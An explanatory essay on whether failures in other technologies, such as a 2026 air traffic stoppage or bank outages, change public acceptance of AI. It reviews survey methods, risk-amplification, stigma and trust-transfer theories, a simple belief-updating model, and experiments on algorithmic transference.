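# Do failures in other technologies change public acceptance of AI?

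## The question and how it can be tested

Public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to use AI systems or to have AI used on or around them. Like opinion of nuclear power or vaccines, it can change after something goes wrong. Most research on such changes covers opinion of the technology that failed. Fewer studies examine spillover, where an event involving one technology changes attitudes to another. If spillover extends to dissimilar technologies, a reactor leak or a payment system crash could make people warier of AI.

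On Friday 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. Officials blamed a technology upgrade that overloaded old equipment and caused gaps in radar and communications, according to ABC News' *Could everything be broken?* (2026). Three days earlier the FAA had begun using SMART nationwide, an AI-supported system that predicts congestion in the air and gives human staff recommended changes. Officials and the company that built SMART said it had nothing to do with the stoppage, but the timing alone prompted questions about the system's risks, according to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026).

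A stranded passenger who hears all this may or may not feel differently about AI in air traffic control or in a hospital. Polling from those weeks does not settle the question. In a YouGov poll from 20 to 23 November, two-thirds of Americans thought major outages had become more frequent than usual, and 65% were at least somewhat worried about major cyberattacks on US computer systems (*Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often*, 2026). Those answers concern outages and cyberattacks, not willingness to use AI, and one poll after an event cannot measure a change.

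### Acceptance, trust and use

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to a system or institution because one expects it to perform well or act fairly, whereas use is a behaviour. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, describes the usual model, in which people judge whether a system deserves trust, the judgement produces an attitude of trust, and the attitude may lead them to rely on the system. But attitudes and behaviour often don't match. In some studies, people reported trusting an AI system and then did not use it, perhaps because they were anxious about new technology or thought the stakes were too high. In one cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

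People can be subject to an algorithm without having accepted it, for example when their benefits office adopts one. Everett and colleagues also cite evidence that people trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves. After the same crash, people may therefore answer "would you ride in one?" and "should the city allow them?" differently.

A fall in trust after a failure is weak evidence that people stopped using AI, and steady user numbers are weak evidence that they are content with it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what people think, feel and do. In its database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, the vast majority of questions on AI measured what people know or believe rather than what they feel or do. Survey results also depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. Two polls with different questions,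 one before and one after an incident, can disagree even if nobody's opinion has changed.

### Four distances

Distance is how far the technology that people judge is from the one that failed. It has four steps:

- Same system: a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, and people become less willing to ride with that operator.
- Same kind of product: after the same crash, people avoid a rival company's robotaxis.
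- Other AI: the crash makes people less willing to let AI software read their medical scans.
- No AI in common: a bank's payment system goes down, and people become less willing to let AI read their scans.

An "unrelated" failure is one that doesn't involve AI. If a robotaxi crash puts people off chatbots, that is spillover within AI, and most of the direct evidence is of this kind. There is little evidence that failures not involving AI affect opinions of AI.

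The "other AI" step includes many kinds of AI, and people do not trust them all equally. In a global survey of 48,340 people that Everett and colleagues discuss, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. A loss of confidence in chatbots might therefore not spread to hospital software.

It can also be hard to tell whether a real failure involved AI. Microsoft had a large email outage in the same days as the ground stop and ruled out malicious "cyber or AI" activity, according to The Citizen's *Microsoft 'deeply sorry' as outage triggers global chaos* (2026). The following Monday, a technical fault at JPMorgan Chase left thousands of customers struggling to reach their accounts, and the bank said it was not a cyberattack (JC Post, *New details*, 2026). A week later, however, Bank of America's chief executive,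 Brian Moynihan, attributed recent banking glitches to real-time AI cybersecurity patching (Betz, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, 2026). Explanations of the wider run of outages also differed. The research chief of Downdetector, which collects outage reports from users, saw "a bit of a coincidence", while Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch software (Gioino, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, 2026). Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thought the outages were probably unconnected, although they had set off fears about AI.

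People's beliefs about the cause of a failure matter here as much as the actual cause. A traveller who wrongly thinks that SMART grounded the planes is reacting to what they believe is an AI failure. A study of unrelated failures therefore has to ask respondents what they think went wrong, or it will count mistaken blame of AI as spillover from a failure that didn't involve AI. Official denials may do little to correct these beliefs. One traveller told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, "I don't necessarily believe what the government says".

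### Two rival answers

That traveller's remark points to a disagreement about where acceptance of AI comes from. One account is that people judge AI by its own record of what it gets right, whom it harms and how often it goes wrong. The other is that most people can't inspect an AI system, so they rely on institutional trust, meaning trust in the bodies that build, use or regulate technology, such as companies, governments and regulators. The two accounts lead to different predictions.

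| Event | If AI's own record matters | If institutional trust matters |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi kills a pedestrian | Acceptance falls most for that robotaxi, less for rival robotaxis, least for other AI | Acceptance of AI falls as far as people lose trust in the company or its regulator |
| A bank outage with no AI in common | No change | Acceptance falls if the outage lowers trust in companies or government |
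| A political scandal with no technical failure | No change | Acceptance moves with trust in government |
| Years of good performance by AI under a distrusted government | Acceptance rises | Acceptance stays low |

Everett and colleagues report evidence that performance matters. How capable people think a system is predicts how much they trust it, and trust drops quickly when algorithms make mistakes, especially on tasks that look easy. But they also find that trust in automation is linked to a general readiness to trust other people. In England, the two correlated at about 0.45 (1 would be a perfect correlation), though the link was weaker in Germany and Singapore. People may therefore form part of their view of AI before any AI system has done anything. This is not direct evidence for the institutional account, because trusting other people is different from trusting a regulator.

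Even a strong correlation between institutional trust and liking for AI would not settle the question. It could arise because trusting people tend to be optimistic about most things, even if no one's opinion of AI changes when their trust in government does. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring the same people repeatedly to see whether their trust and their opinion of AI change together. The direction of any change is also uncertain, since someone who has given up on officials might welcome a machine in their place.

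A mixed answer is probably more likely than either pure one. Institutional trust could set the general level of acceptance while AI incidents cause temporary drops. Or an incident might do lasting damage to acceptance only where people already doubt that the company or regulator will put things right. In that case, the same crash would change opinion sharply in one country and hardly at all in another.

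### Before-and-after surveys

An experiment can describe a failure to volunteers and record how they react, but it cannot reproduce weeks of real headlines and inconvenience. To study actual events, researchers often compare survey answers from before and after an event that the survey was not designed around. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2019) examines the version of this method in which the event happens while a single survey is being conducted. People who answered before the event form the control group, and people who answered after it form the treatment group. The comparison measures the event's effect only if nothing else that differs between the two periods affects the answers and the moment at which each person answers is as good as random.

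Muñoz and colleagues tried the method on the terrorist attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015, which happened while the European Social Survey was interviewing people in France. People interviewed after the attack rated their satisfaction with the national government 0.88 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those interviewed before it. But they were also younger, better educated, harder to reach and less likely to support the governing party. When the researchers kept only interviews within twenty days of the attack, reweighted the respondents to make the groups match and adjusted for region, the estimated rise was 1.07 points.

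Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, write the error in such a comparison as a sum:

bias = demographic bias + temporal bias + anticipation bias + differential misreporting

Demographic bias arises when different kinds of people answer before and after the event. Temporal bias is the change in opinion that would have happened over those days without the event. Anticipation bias arises when people respond to an event before it happens, which should be negligible for a sudden crash or outage. Differential misreporting means that people answer less candidly or less carefully in one period than in the other. These biases can also offset a real effect, so the event may have changed opinion even if the measured average stays the same.

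Temporal bias is a serious problem for studies of AI acceptance. The ground stop, the Microsoft outage and the Chase outage happened within days of one another, alongside a scandal around an AI billionaire, drones over an air base and an overturned cruise ship. If a survey had found lower acceptance of AI at the end of that week, researchers could not have attributed the fall to any one of these events. Opinion may also have been changing already. On 13 October, a month before the ground stop, House Democrats had asked for an audit of SMART, citing doubts about its reliability. To check for such drift, Muñoz and colleagues suggest dividing the interviews from before the event at their midpoint and testing for an "effect" there, where nothing happened.

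A changing mix of respondents can be just as misleading. In 18 of the 21 countries in the European Social Survey's 2014 round, people who needed more contact attempts tended to answer later. Muñoz and colleagues found that early respondents were on the whole older, less educated and less likely to have a job. Dreksler and colleagues note that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it. If late respondents know more about AI, their optimism could hide a fall in acceptance.

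Each remedy has a drawback. Narrowing the French survey to twenty days either side of the event cut it from 1,867 people to 310. With 310 people split evenly between before and after, the margin of error on a change in a yes-or-no answer is about eleven percentage points, so a spillover effect of three or four points would be too small to detect. Bertoli and colleagues show that filling separate quotas by age, sex and so on before and after an event can increase the bias under some conditions. Interviewing the same people twice avoids a changing mix of respondents, but people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them, which makes the event's effect look smaller than it was. A longer gap between interviews gives other events more time to affect their answers.

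News of a failure spreads awareness as well as fear. Suppose that before a robotaxi crash 40% of people support robotaxis, 30% oppose them and 30% have no opinion, and that afterwards the figures are 45%, 40% and 15%. Opposition has risen by ten points, but support has also risen by five, and possibly nobody has switched sides. For this reason, Muñoz and colleagues recommend comparing the share of "don't know" answers before and after an event. Many other people never hear about the event at all. Bertoli and colleagues count them as having lived through it with no effect. This works for studying the public as a whole but not for studying how informed people react, because a small average change could mean a mild reaction by everyone or a strong one by a few.

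### What a comparison technology adds

The hardest thing to know is how opinion of AI would have changed without the event. Researchers can estimate this from opinion of a comparison technology that the event should not affect. If willingness to ride in a robotaxi falls by six points after a crash while willingness to ride in a cable car falls by two in the same survey, the crash accounts for about four points of the fall. This assumes that opinion of both would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so the choice of comparison matters. Muñoz and colleagues advise measuring an outcome that is as similar as possible to the attitude under study and subject to the same outside influences, except the event itself. Only 13 of the 44 published studies they reviewed tested any outcome that the event should not have affected.

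Choosing a comparison technology is harder when the failure did not involve AI. Suppose researchers want to know whether a bank outage lowers acceptance of AI, and they use gene-edited crops as the comparison. If people's acceptance of a technology depends on their trust in companies and regulators, an outage that damages that trust could lower opinion of gene-edited crops too. Subtracting that fall from the fall in acceptance of AI would remove the effect the researchers were looking for, and they would wrongly conclude that the outage had not mattered.

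It is better to compare AI with several technologies than with one. Gene-edited crops depend on regulators that most people cannot check, while bicycles hardly depend on regulators at all. If support for AI and the crops falls after a bank outage but support for bicycles does not, a loss of trust in institutions becomes a plausible explanation. If only AI loses support, people may have blamed AI for the outage, or some AI news may have broken in the same week. A fall in all three would suggest a gloomier mood or a different set of respondents. Researchers would still need to measure the same people's trust in institutions before and after the outage, because Muñoz and colleagues caution that another event could be the cause even when a comparison behaves exactly as expected.

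## Why one technology's failure might affect another

A bank outage could lower acceptance of AI in several ways besides reducing trust in institutions. News coverage can turn a small accident into a large public issue. People may see an accident as a warning of worse to come, and one product's bad image can spread to similar products. People also judge unfamiliar things by what they associate with them. Researchers developed most of these ideas before 2010 while studying nuclear power, food scares and online shops, so applying them to AI takes some extrapolation.

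### The social amplification of risk

Risk analysts traditionally score a danger by multiplying the probability of harm by its size, but that score often fails to predict how the public reacts. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause widespread concern and heavy economic losses. They argued that people, groups and institutions alter information about a risk as they pass it on, and that their responses then have consequences of their own. They used "amplification" to cover weakening as well as strengthening. Their examples of serious, well-documented hazards that drew little public interest include indoor radon and driving without a seat belt.

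Suppose a hospital's billing software, which contains no AI, sends thousands of patients inflated bills. In the framework, this is the risk event. Risk events include accidents, discoveries of pollution and reports of exposure, so an event need not injure anyone.

The event produces signals, or pieces of information about the risk. One message can contain a fact (the software overcharged 4,000 patients), an inference (the hospital doesn't check its systems), a value judgement (no hospital should take that chance) and a symbol (the faceless computer). Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or removing symbols might be the most powerful way to strengthen or weaken a message.

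The signals then pass through "amplification stations": the experts who assess the risk, the body that manages it, the news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders, public agencies, and people's friends and colleagues. Each station drops some signals, strengthens others and may add new ones. The public's response also depends on how much information there is, how disputed and dramatic it is, and what associations its wording carries. A hundred stories about the hospital bills would push other news aside and remind readers of earlier blunders. If two software experts disagreed on television about the cause, viewers might conclude that nobody understood it. Balanced coverage might not calm people, because reassuring claims may not offset frightening ones.

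People respond to the information about a risk that reaches them. Nobody can study every risk in detail, so people use rules of thumb and compare their interpretations with those of people around them. If a political campaign takes up the issue, opinions tend to harden along group lines, and new information becomes less likely to change them. People then tolerate the risk or act against it or whoever manages it.

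These responses cause secondary impacts beyond the original harm, including lost sales, lower property prices, protests, new regulation, higher insurance costs and lasting hostility to technology. They also include "repercussions on other technologies", such as lower public acceptance, and the erosion of public trust in institutions. People notice these impacts and react to them in turn. Kasperson and colleagues compare the spread to ripples from a stone dropped into a pond, which reach the victims first, then the company or agency, and in extreme cases the whole industry or other fields with similar problems. In the hospital example, the outermost ripple might be patients who refuse to let AI read their scans.

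That last step was a hypothesis. The paper describes a "fledgling conceptual framework" and uses the word "hypothesize" for its main steps. Its clearest example of a ripple involves only one kind of product. Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French producers were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than 25%. The only support the paper gives for spillover to a different technology is a remark that the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident "may even have increased" concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. Twenty-four years later, in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, Kasperson (2012) still wrote only that ripples "may" reach unrelated technologies. He listed how people lose and regain trust as a research priority.

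Some field evidence suggests that experience with one technology can affect support for another. *Public Responses to Technological Risks* (Freudenburg and Pastor, 1992), a review by two sociologists, describes a comparison of two outwardly similar communities in Michigan where planners were considering a giant particle accelerator. One community gave the project relatively little support, and the researchers attributed this partly to a "risk perception shadow" from its earlier experience with a nuclear power facility. But the study compared only two places, which may have differed in unmeasured ways, and both technologies call radiation to mind.

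### Accidents as signals

The number of deaths in an accident is a poor guide to how far concern will spread. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic explained this with the idea of signal value, which Kasperson and colleagues adopted. An event with high signal value affects opinion mainly through what it seems to reveal about future risk. A train wreck may kill many people but cause little wider disturbance, because the public knows trains and roughly how they crash. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may cause great concern if people take it to mean that nobody fully understands or controls the reactor, since worse accidents might follow.

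On this account, a fault in an AI system should worry people more than an equally harmful fault in a cash machine, because few people know why an AI system makes a particular mistake or what it might do next. An ordinary bank outage is annoying, but it is familiar, like the train wreck, and reveals little about AI.

However, a familiar kind of failure can have a high signal value if it reveals something about the people in charge. Kasperson and colleagues list five events with potentially high signal value and the message the public might take from each. One message, that a new and possibly catastrophic risk has emerged, is mainly about the hazard, and the other four are about people. For example, when a regulator resigns on grounds of conscience, the public may conclude that managers are hiding the risks. When scientists argue over an epidemiological study, the public may conclude that the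 experts don't understand the hazard.

What a failure reveals about the people in charge can affect trust in everything else they manage. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, summarise decades of research as showing that people place more trust in those they see as knowledgeable, similar to themselves and honest. A billing error casts doubt on one hospital's competence. If the health ministry knew of the error and concealed it, the concealment also casts doubt on the ministry's honesty, and that doubt can carry over to AI if the same ministry approves AI for reading scans. Experience sometimes supports such doubts. Freudenburg and Pastor cite a summary of toxic waste cases that includes 19 in which residents noticed the contamination before officials did. Residents judged the official response inadequate in 18 of them.

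### Stigma

Stigma is a lasting negative mark on a technology, place or product that leads people to avoid it. Unlike signal value, it doesn't require any conclusion about future accidents. *Coping with Stigma* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997) proposes that experience and news attach good or bad feelings to mental images, and that a bad feeling works as an alarm. Someone may avoid a product because of the image that comes to mind, without considering how likely the product is to cause harm.

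Researchers studying a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada wanted to know whether it would put people off Las Vegas and the rest of the state. They asked people what came to mind when they thought of various cities, had them rate each image from very negative to very positive, and added up the ratings. One respondent's images of San Diego (nice beaches, a zoo) added up to +10, while those of Los Angeles (smog, dirt, drugs) added up to −9. These scores predicted well where people said they would like to live, work and take holidays. In one study they also predicted where people actually went on holiday over the next 18 months.

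People associated a nuclear waste repository with words such as "death" and "pollution". Nevada had hosted nuclear weapons tests for decades, and a modest share of the images people associated with the state were nuclear. People with nuclear images were much less interested in a holiday there. The test site's bad image therefore seems to have spread to the whole state, including parts unconnected with the tests. But the evidence is correlational, and some people may have thought of nuclear tests because they already disliked Nevada.

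A vivid image of an accident can also outweigh its very low probability. In the 1970s, energy companies wanted to build a liquefied natural gas terminal in California, and Oxnard was one of the proposed sites. Opponents used a consultant's worst-case maps, which showed where the gas cloud from an accident might spread in different winds. Every resident could find their house under the cloud on at least one map. The maps did not give the probabilities, which experts estimated to be extremely low. California's legislature later passed a new siting law whose criteria excluded Oxnard.

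Avoidance is sometimes justified. Kunreuther and Slovic argue that a restaurant with careless hygiene deserves its stigma, and that the threat of stigma may deter other restaurants from carelessness. Whether a failure affects acceptance of AI probably depends largely on whether the image it leaves also fits AI. A payroll program that wrongly flags honest employees for theft could leave an image of computers wrongly flagging people, which many might also connect with AI. A leaking reactor is less likely to leave such an image. Kunreuther and Slovic did not test whether stigma carries over between technologies in this way, and Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 1988 that researchers still needed to find out how long stigma lasts.

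### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

If bad events damage trust more than good events repair it, a series of failures in different industries could wear down trust in regulators, even if most technologies worked well. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic explained public conflicts over risk by distrust rather than ignorance, and argued that technological and social changes "systematically destroy trust". According to *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), Slovic compared the effects of good and bad events on college students' trust and found that the bad events had a much stronger effect. Slovic called this the asymmetry principle and attributed it to psychological tendencies that later researchers labelled "negativity bias".

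Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that bad events affected trust more than good ones. But they suggested that this might depend on what people already believe. Many people in Britain distrusted genetically modified food, so bad news agreed with their existing opinion and good news did not. A public that starts out favourable might react differently.

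Existing trust can also protect against bad news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, about the nuclear power and food industries, in which people's reactions to news depended on whether it was good or bad and on how much they had trusted the industry beforehand. The same outage could therefore reduce trust in a regulator among people who already doubted it and have little effect on everyone else.

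Trust can fall faster than it recovers even when people reason without bias. Suppose that a safe system fails on one day in 1,000 and a dangerous system on one day in 100, and that someone doesn't know which kind they are dealing with. One failure multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by ten. One day without a failure lowers those odds by less than 1%, so it takes about 250 days without a failure to cancel out a single failure.

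In the surveys, people said how particular events would affect their trust. Their answers show little about how long a real loss of trust lasts, and nothing about whether it extends to a different technology.

### Trust transfer

Research on trust transfer examines how people's opinion of one thing affects their opinion of another. Stewart (2003), in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, studied why shoppers trust websites they have never used. In an experiment, a link from one site to another made participants more likely to think that the two organisations did business together and resembled each other. Those impressions increased trust in the linked site. Adding a picture of a building, which suggested that the company had a physical shop, increased people's stated intention to buy.

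Trust transfers from one thing to another only if people think the two are linked, whether or not they are. *Links Are Everywhere* (Stewart and Malaga, 2003) connects this to entitativity, the social psychology term for how far separate things seem to form a group. Families and work teams seem more like groups than people queuing at a bank do. When things seem to form a group, people tend to apply what they learn about some members to the others. A chatbot and a program that reads X-rays may have different makers and different faults, but both are called AI, and people who see AI systems as one group may judge them alike.

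Most of this research examined how an unknown company gains trust from a link to a trusted one. Stewart and Malaga suggested that trust could also fall, and tested the idea in a pilot with 52 people who evaluated a travel website. An unfamiliar company had an average trust score of 53.6 when it appeared in a list of well-known firms, 48.9 when it appeared alone and 45.6 when it appeared among other unknown firms. The scores were in the predicted order, but the differences between individual pairs of conditions were not statistically significant. A well-known company's score did not change significantly. Describing the companies as partners rather than as a random list also made no significant difference, which counts somewhat against the theory. The pilot included only well-known and unknown companies, none of which had failed.

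One technology's failure can also make another look better. *Contrast and Assimilation Effects on Consumers’ Trust in Internet Companies* (Stewart and Malaga, 2009) treats the links around a company as a context that may bias how people judge it. Assimilation means that people judge the company to be more like those around it, and contrast means that they judge it to be less like them. Through contrast, a newer AI system might seem more attractive after a series of failures in old banking software.

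People may transfer trust from institutions too. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) write in *Conditional Values* that much of the research on AI governance implies that people who trust institutions are more likely to trust AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, concludes that people with weak trust in national institutions tend to extend their scepticism to AI. But the effect can go the other way. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), people chose guidance from AI more often when they trusted the human sources less. Flanders and Nungsari call the first pattern stewardship, where people welcome AI because they trust institutions to govern it, and the second substitution, where they welcome it as an alternative to people or institutions they distrust. If both exist, a scandal that damages trust in government could raise acceptance of AI in some groups and lower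 it in others, and the average might not change.

### When spillover is reasonable

Whether spillover is an overreaction depends on what the two technologies actually have in common. In a simple model, a person's belief about a technology's safety has two parts. The shared part covers what it has in common with the other technology, such as methods, suppliers or a regulator, and the specific part covers everything else. Variance measures how uncertain the person is about each part before any news. In this example, the variance is 1 for the shared part and 3 for the specific part, for a total of 4 for each technology. News is imperfect evidence because an accident can be bad luck and a report can be wrong, and this noise also has a variance of 4.

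News then arrives about technology B that is 4 units worse than expected. If the uncertainties follow bell curves and the three sources are independent, the rules of probability give:

fall in belief about B = 4 × (1 + 3) / (1 + 3 + 4) = 2

fall in belief about A = 4 × 1 / (1 + 3 + 4) = 0.5

Belief about B falls by only half of the surprise because the other half is probably noise. Belief about A falls by a quarter as much as belief about B, because only the shared part of the news is relevant to A, and that part accounts for 1 / (1 + 3) of the variance excluding noise. Noise doesn't affect this ratio. If the news came from an unreliable source and its noise variance were 12, belief about B would fall by 1 and belief about A by 0.25.

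Some people overrate the shared part. Suppose they give it a variance of 3 and the specific part a variance of 1. The total is still 4, so their belief about B still falls by 2, as it should. But their belief about A falls by 1.5, three times as much as it should. A survey with questions only about B would not reveal the mistake. Others may see no connection between the technologies and leave their opinion of A unchanged, when they should lower it slightly.

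Technologies can share institutions as well as engineering. Freudenburg and Pastor describe a 1975 study by America's nuclear regulator which concluded that an average citizen was less likely to die because of a nuclear power plant than because of a falling meteorite. A later analysis compared the study's detailed estimates with how plants had performed, and every value from actual operation fell outside the study's 90% confidence ranges. A person who learned this would have good reason to have less confidence in other safety estimates made in the same way, including those for technologies that don't involve radiation.

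Some news is only about the shared part. Suppose an inquiry finds that the regulator responsible for both A and B never read the safety tests. If this news is also 4 units worse than expected, with the same noise, belief in each technology falls by 4 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.8. Belief in B falls less than it would after an accident, but belief in A falls more, since an accident would lower it by only 0.5. A minor failure followed by a cover-up could therefore cause more spillover than a serious accident that officials handled openly.

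An accident in B also changes people's beliefs about A less if they have experience with A. If a person has already observed A, with a noise variance of 1, the accident lowers their belief about A by only about 0.1 instead of 0.5, because they have less need to learn about A from B. This agrees with Stewart and Malaga's pilot, in which the surrounding list affected trust in the unfamiliar company but not in the well-known one, although the pilot is too small to be strong evidence. The smaller drop also suggests that regular users of an AI system should react less to failures elsewhere than people who have only read about the system.

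Experiments show that people carry beliefs over from one task to another when they use a single AI system. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. They scripted the AI's answers so that its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. When a person's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. In the model, about a third of the variance is shared between tasks. If one system performs both tasks, its performance on one is some evidence about the other, so some carryover is reasonable, although Biswas and colleagues regard a complete reset as the rational response. The result could also partly reflect optimistic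 people, who give high estimates for everything.

Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction but at only about half the rate implied by probability theory. People can revise too slowly and also overrate the shared part. In the model above, someone who made both mistakes would be too forgiving of B, the technology that failed, lowering their belief about it by 1 instead of 2. They would also be too harsh on A, lowering their belief about it by 0.75 instead of 0.5.

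### What each theory predicts

The theories all predict that acceptance of the system that failed will fall, but they differ on how far the effect spreads and what it depends on. In the last row of the table, belief in the failed technology again falls by 2, and the shared part makes up all, half, a quarter and then a twentieth of the variance. These shares are only illustrations, since nobody knows the true values.

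| Theory | Same system | Same kind of product | Other AI | No AI in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social amplification | Fall, larger after heavy or dramatic coverage | Fall if concern reaches the whole industry | Fall possible | Fall possible, with no clear conditions |
| Signal value | Large fall if the system seems poorly understood | Fall if rivals seem equally hard to control | Fall if the event suggests that nobody controls AI | Fall if the event discredits people who also oversee AI |
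| Stigma | Avoidance | Avoidance, even of rivals with a good record | Avoidance if the same bad image fits | Avoidance if the same bad image fits |
| Trust transfer | Not needed, as people judge the system directly | Fall if people see the products as a group | Fall if people see all AI as a group | No change without a perceived link; a rise is possible through contrast |
| Shared-part model | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

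The asymmetry principle has no row because it is about the difference between good and bad news, not distance. Combined with any of the other theories, it implies that a failure will lower acceptance of neighbouring technologies more than an equally notable success raises it.

Researchers studying an unrelated failure should therefore ask people what they think the two technologies have in common. If acceptance of AI falls only among people who believe that the same regulator or company is responsible for both, trust transfer or signal value is the likely explanation. If it falls among people who see no such connection, stigma or a general drop in mood becomes more plausible. Researchers can use the shared-part model to judge whether a fall is excessive only if they have an independent estimate of how much the technologies actually share. They could estimate this from accident records for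 two versions of the same driving software, but any figure for a payment system and a medical AI would be close to a guess.

The social amplification framework has a deeper problem, because it fits almost any outcome. If a bank outage lowers acceptance of AI, that counts as amplification, and if acceptance doesn't change, that counts as weakening. An analyst can nearly always explain a strong reaction afterwards by pointing to heavy coverage or a dispute among experts, and a weak one by pointing to a reassuring official or a competing news story. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged part of this, writing that a full theory would have to explain why some risks are amplified more than others, and that its power to predict particular public responses "must await the test of time".

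It is also unclear what should count as amplification. Kasperson and colleagues reject the idea of a "true" risk that society distorts, yet their examples depend on a gap between public concern and expert assessment. If the experts are wrong, as the nuclear regulator's were, some of what looks like amplification is the public judging the risk more accurately. Freudenburg and Pastor make a related complaint that risk researchers tend to ask why people reject a technology and seldom ask why industry develops technologies that people reject.

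The framework could still produce predictions, but researchers would have to score the first few days of an event's coverage for volume, dispute, drama and symbolism, state how far they expect concern to spread, and only then measure opinion of other technologies. They would also have to include events that are quickly forgotten, because famous accidents are all cases in which the public did react.

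## Experiments on how failures are generalised

Researchers can test spillover directly by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a story about a failure, then asking them about a different system. Because of the random assignment, the groups should differ only in what they read, which is not guaranteed in a before-and-after survey. Nearly all of these experiments begin with a failed algorithm or AI system, so they test spillover within AI.

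### Algorithmic transference

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. The main finding was that people generalise one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalise one person's failure to other people, an effect the paper calls "algorithmic transference".

Participants in Study 1a read an adapted news report about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas whose home care dropped from 56 hours a week to 32 after the state recalculated it. Half read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm working for the state of Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The second group rated a person doing the same job.

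Study 1b used a report on Universal Credit, a British welfare payment, and questions about Social Security calculations in Arkansas. Study 1c used Michigan's false accusations of unemployment fraud, and its participants all worked or had trained in computing or high technology. Study 2 used a description of wrong unemployment payments in Michigan and questions about Arkansas.

| Study | Participants | Algorithm likely to fail | Person likely to fail | Effect size (d) |
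|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 1b: Social Security | 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 1c: benefit fraud | 202 technology specialists | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| 2: unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If d is 0.35, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the person story about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In Study 2 this happens about 65% of the time. The effect is modest but appeared in every sample, including the specialists.

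In all four studies, the failed algorithm and the one people judged did similar work for different governments. The results therefore do not show whether a benefits algorithm's mistakes would make people less accepting of a chatbot or a robotaxi.

Some of the human versions are also rather odd, because the researchers took real stories about software and replaced the algorithm with a person. In Study 1b, a poorly trained person miscalculates welfare payments for people across the UK. Readers may have inferred little about officials elsewhere from such an arrangement, which would widen the gap between the two versions.

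### Why people generalise from one algorithm to another

People tend to see members of groups they don't belong to as more alike than members of their own group. Longoni and colleagues proposed that people see algorithms this way too. Separately, they asked 300 people to rate how much algorithms and human officials belonged to the same group as themselves. Algorithms averaged 1.86 out of 7 and officials 5.34.

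Study 2 tested whether perceived sameness explains transference. All participants first read that states get between 35% and 40% of unemployment benefit calculations wrong, so that they would start with similar ideas about ordinary error rates. They then predicted whether the second algorithm or person would fail, and rated how similar such algorithms or people were to each other. Algorithms scored 5.60 for sameness and people 4.46.

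The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure came through perceived sameness. Perceived sameness accounted for 0.48 points, and the remaining 0.19 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But participants rated sameness after making their predictions, so some may have called algorithms alike to justify those predictions.

Ignorance of AI did not seem to be the cause. In Study 2, participants took a 16-question quiz on AI and algorithms, and those with high scores transferred the failure as much as those with low scores. In Study 4, however, which had 400 participants, the gap between algorithm and person was significant only among those who scored above 3.17 on a five-point scale of discomfort with new technology. This resembles the British finding on genetically modified food, where bad news agreed with what many people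 already believed.

Study 3 changed perceived sameness directly, which is stronger evidence than the mediation analysis. Some of its 403 participants also read that states use different contractors and that the algorithms have too little in common to be grouped together easily. Without this message, the average rating was 5.28 for the algorithm and 4.39 for the person. With it, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

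The message was very strong, cutting the perceived sameness of the algorithms from 5.34 to 2.63 in a follow-up check. An agency's press office would probably achieve less with a sentence in a news story. The message would also be misleading if two states had bought their software from the same supplier.

In Study 5, human oversight removed the effect as well. Participants read that an algorithm in Michigan had got most disability benefit calculations wrong. They rated the chance of error by Ohio's algorithm at 5.39 when it would make the final decision by itself, and at 4.30 when it would only assist a person who made the final decision. The lower rating was no higher than the 4.60 that other participants gave a human official after a human failure.

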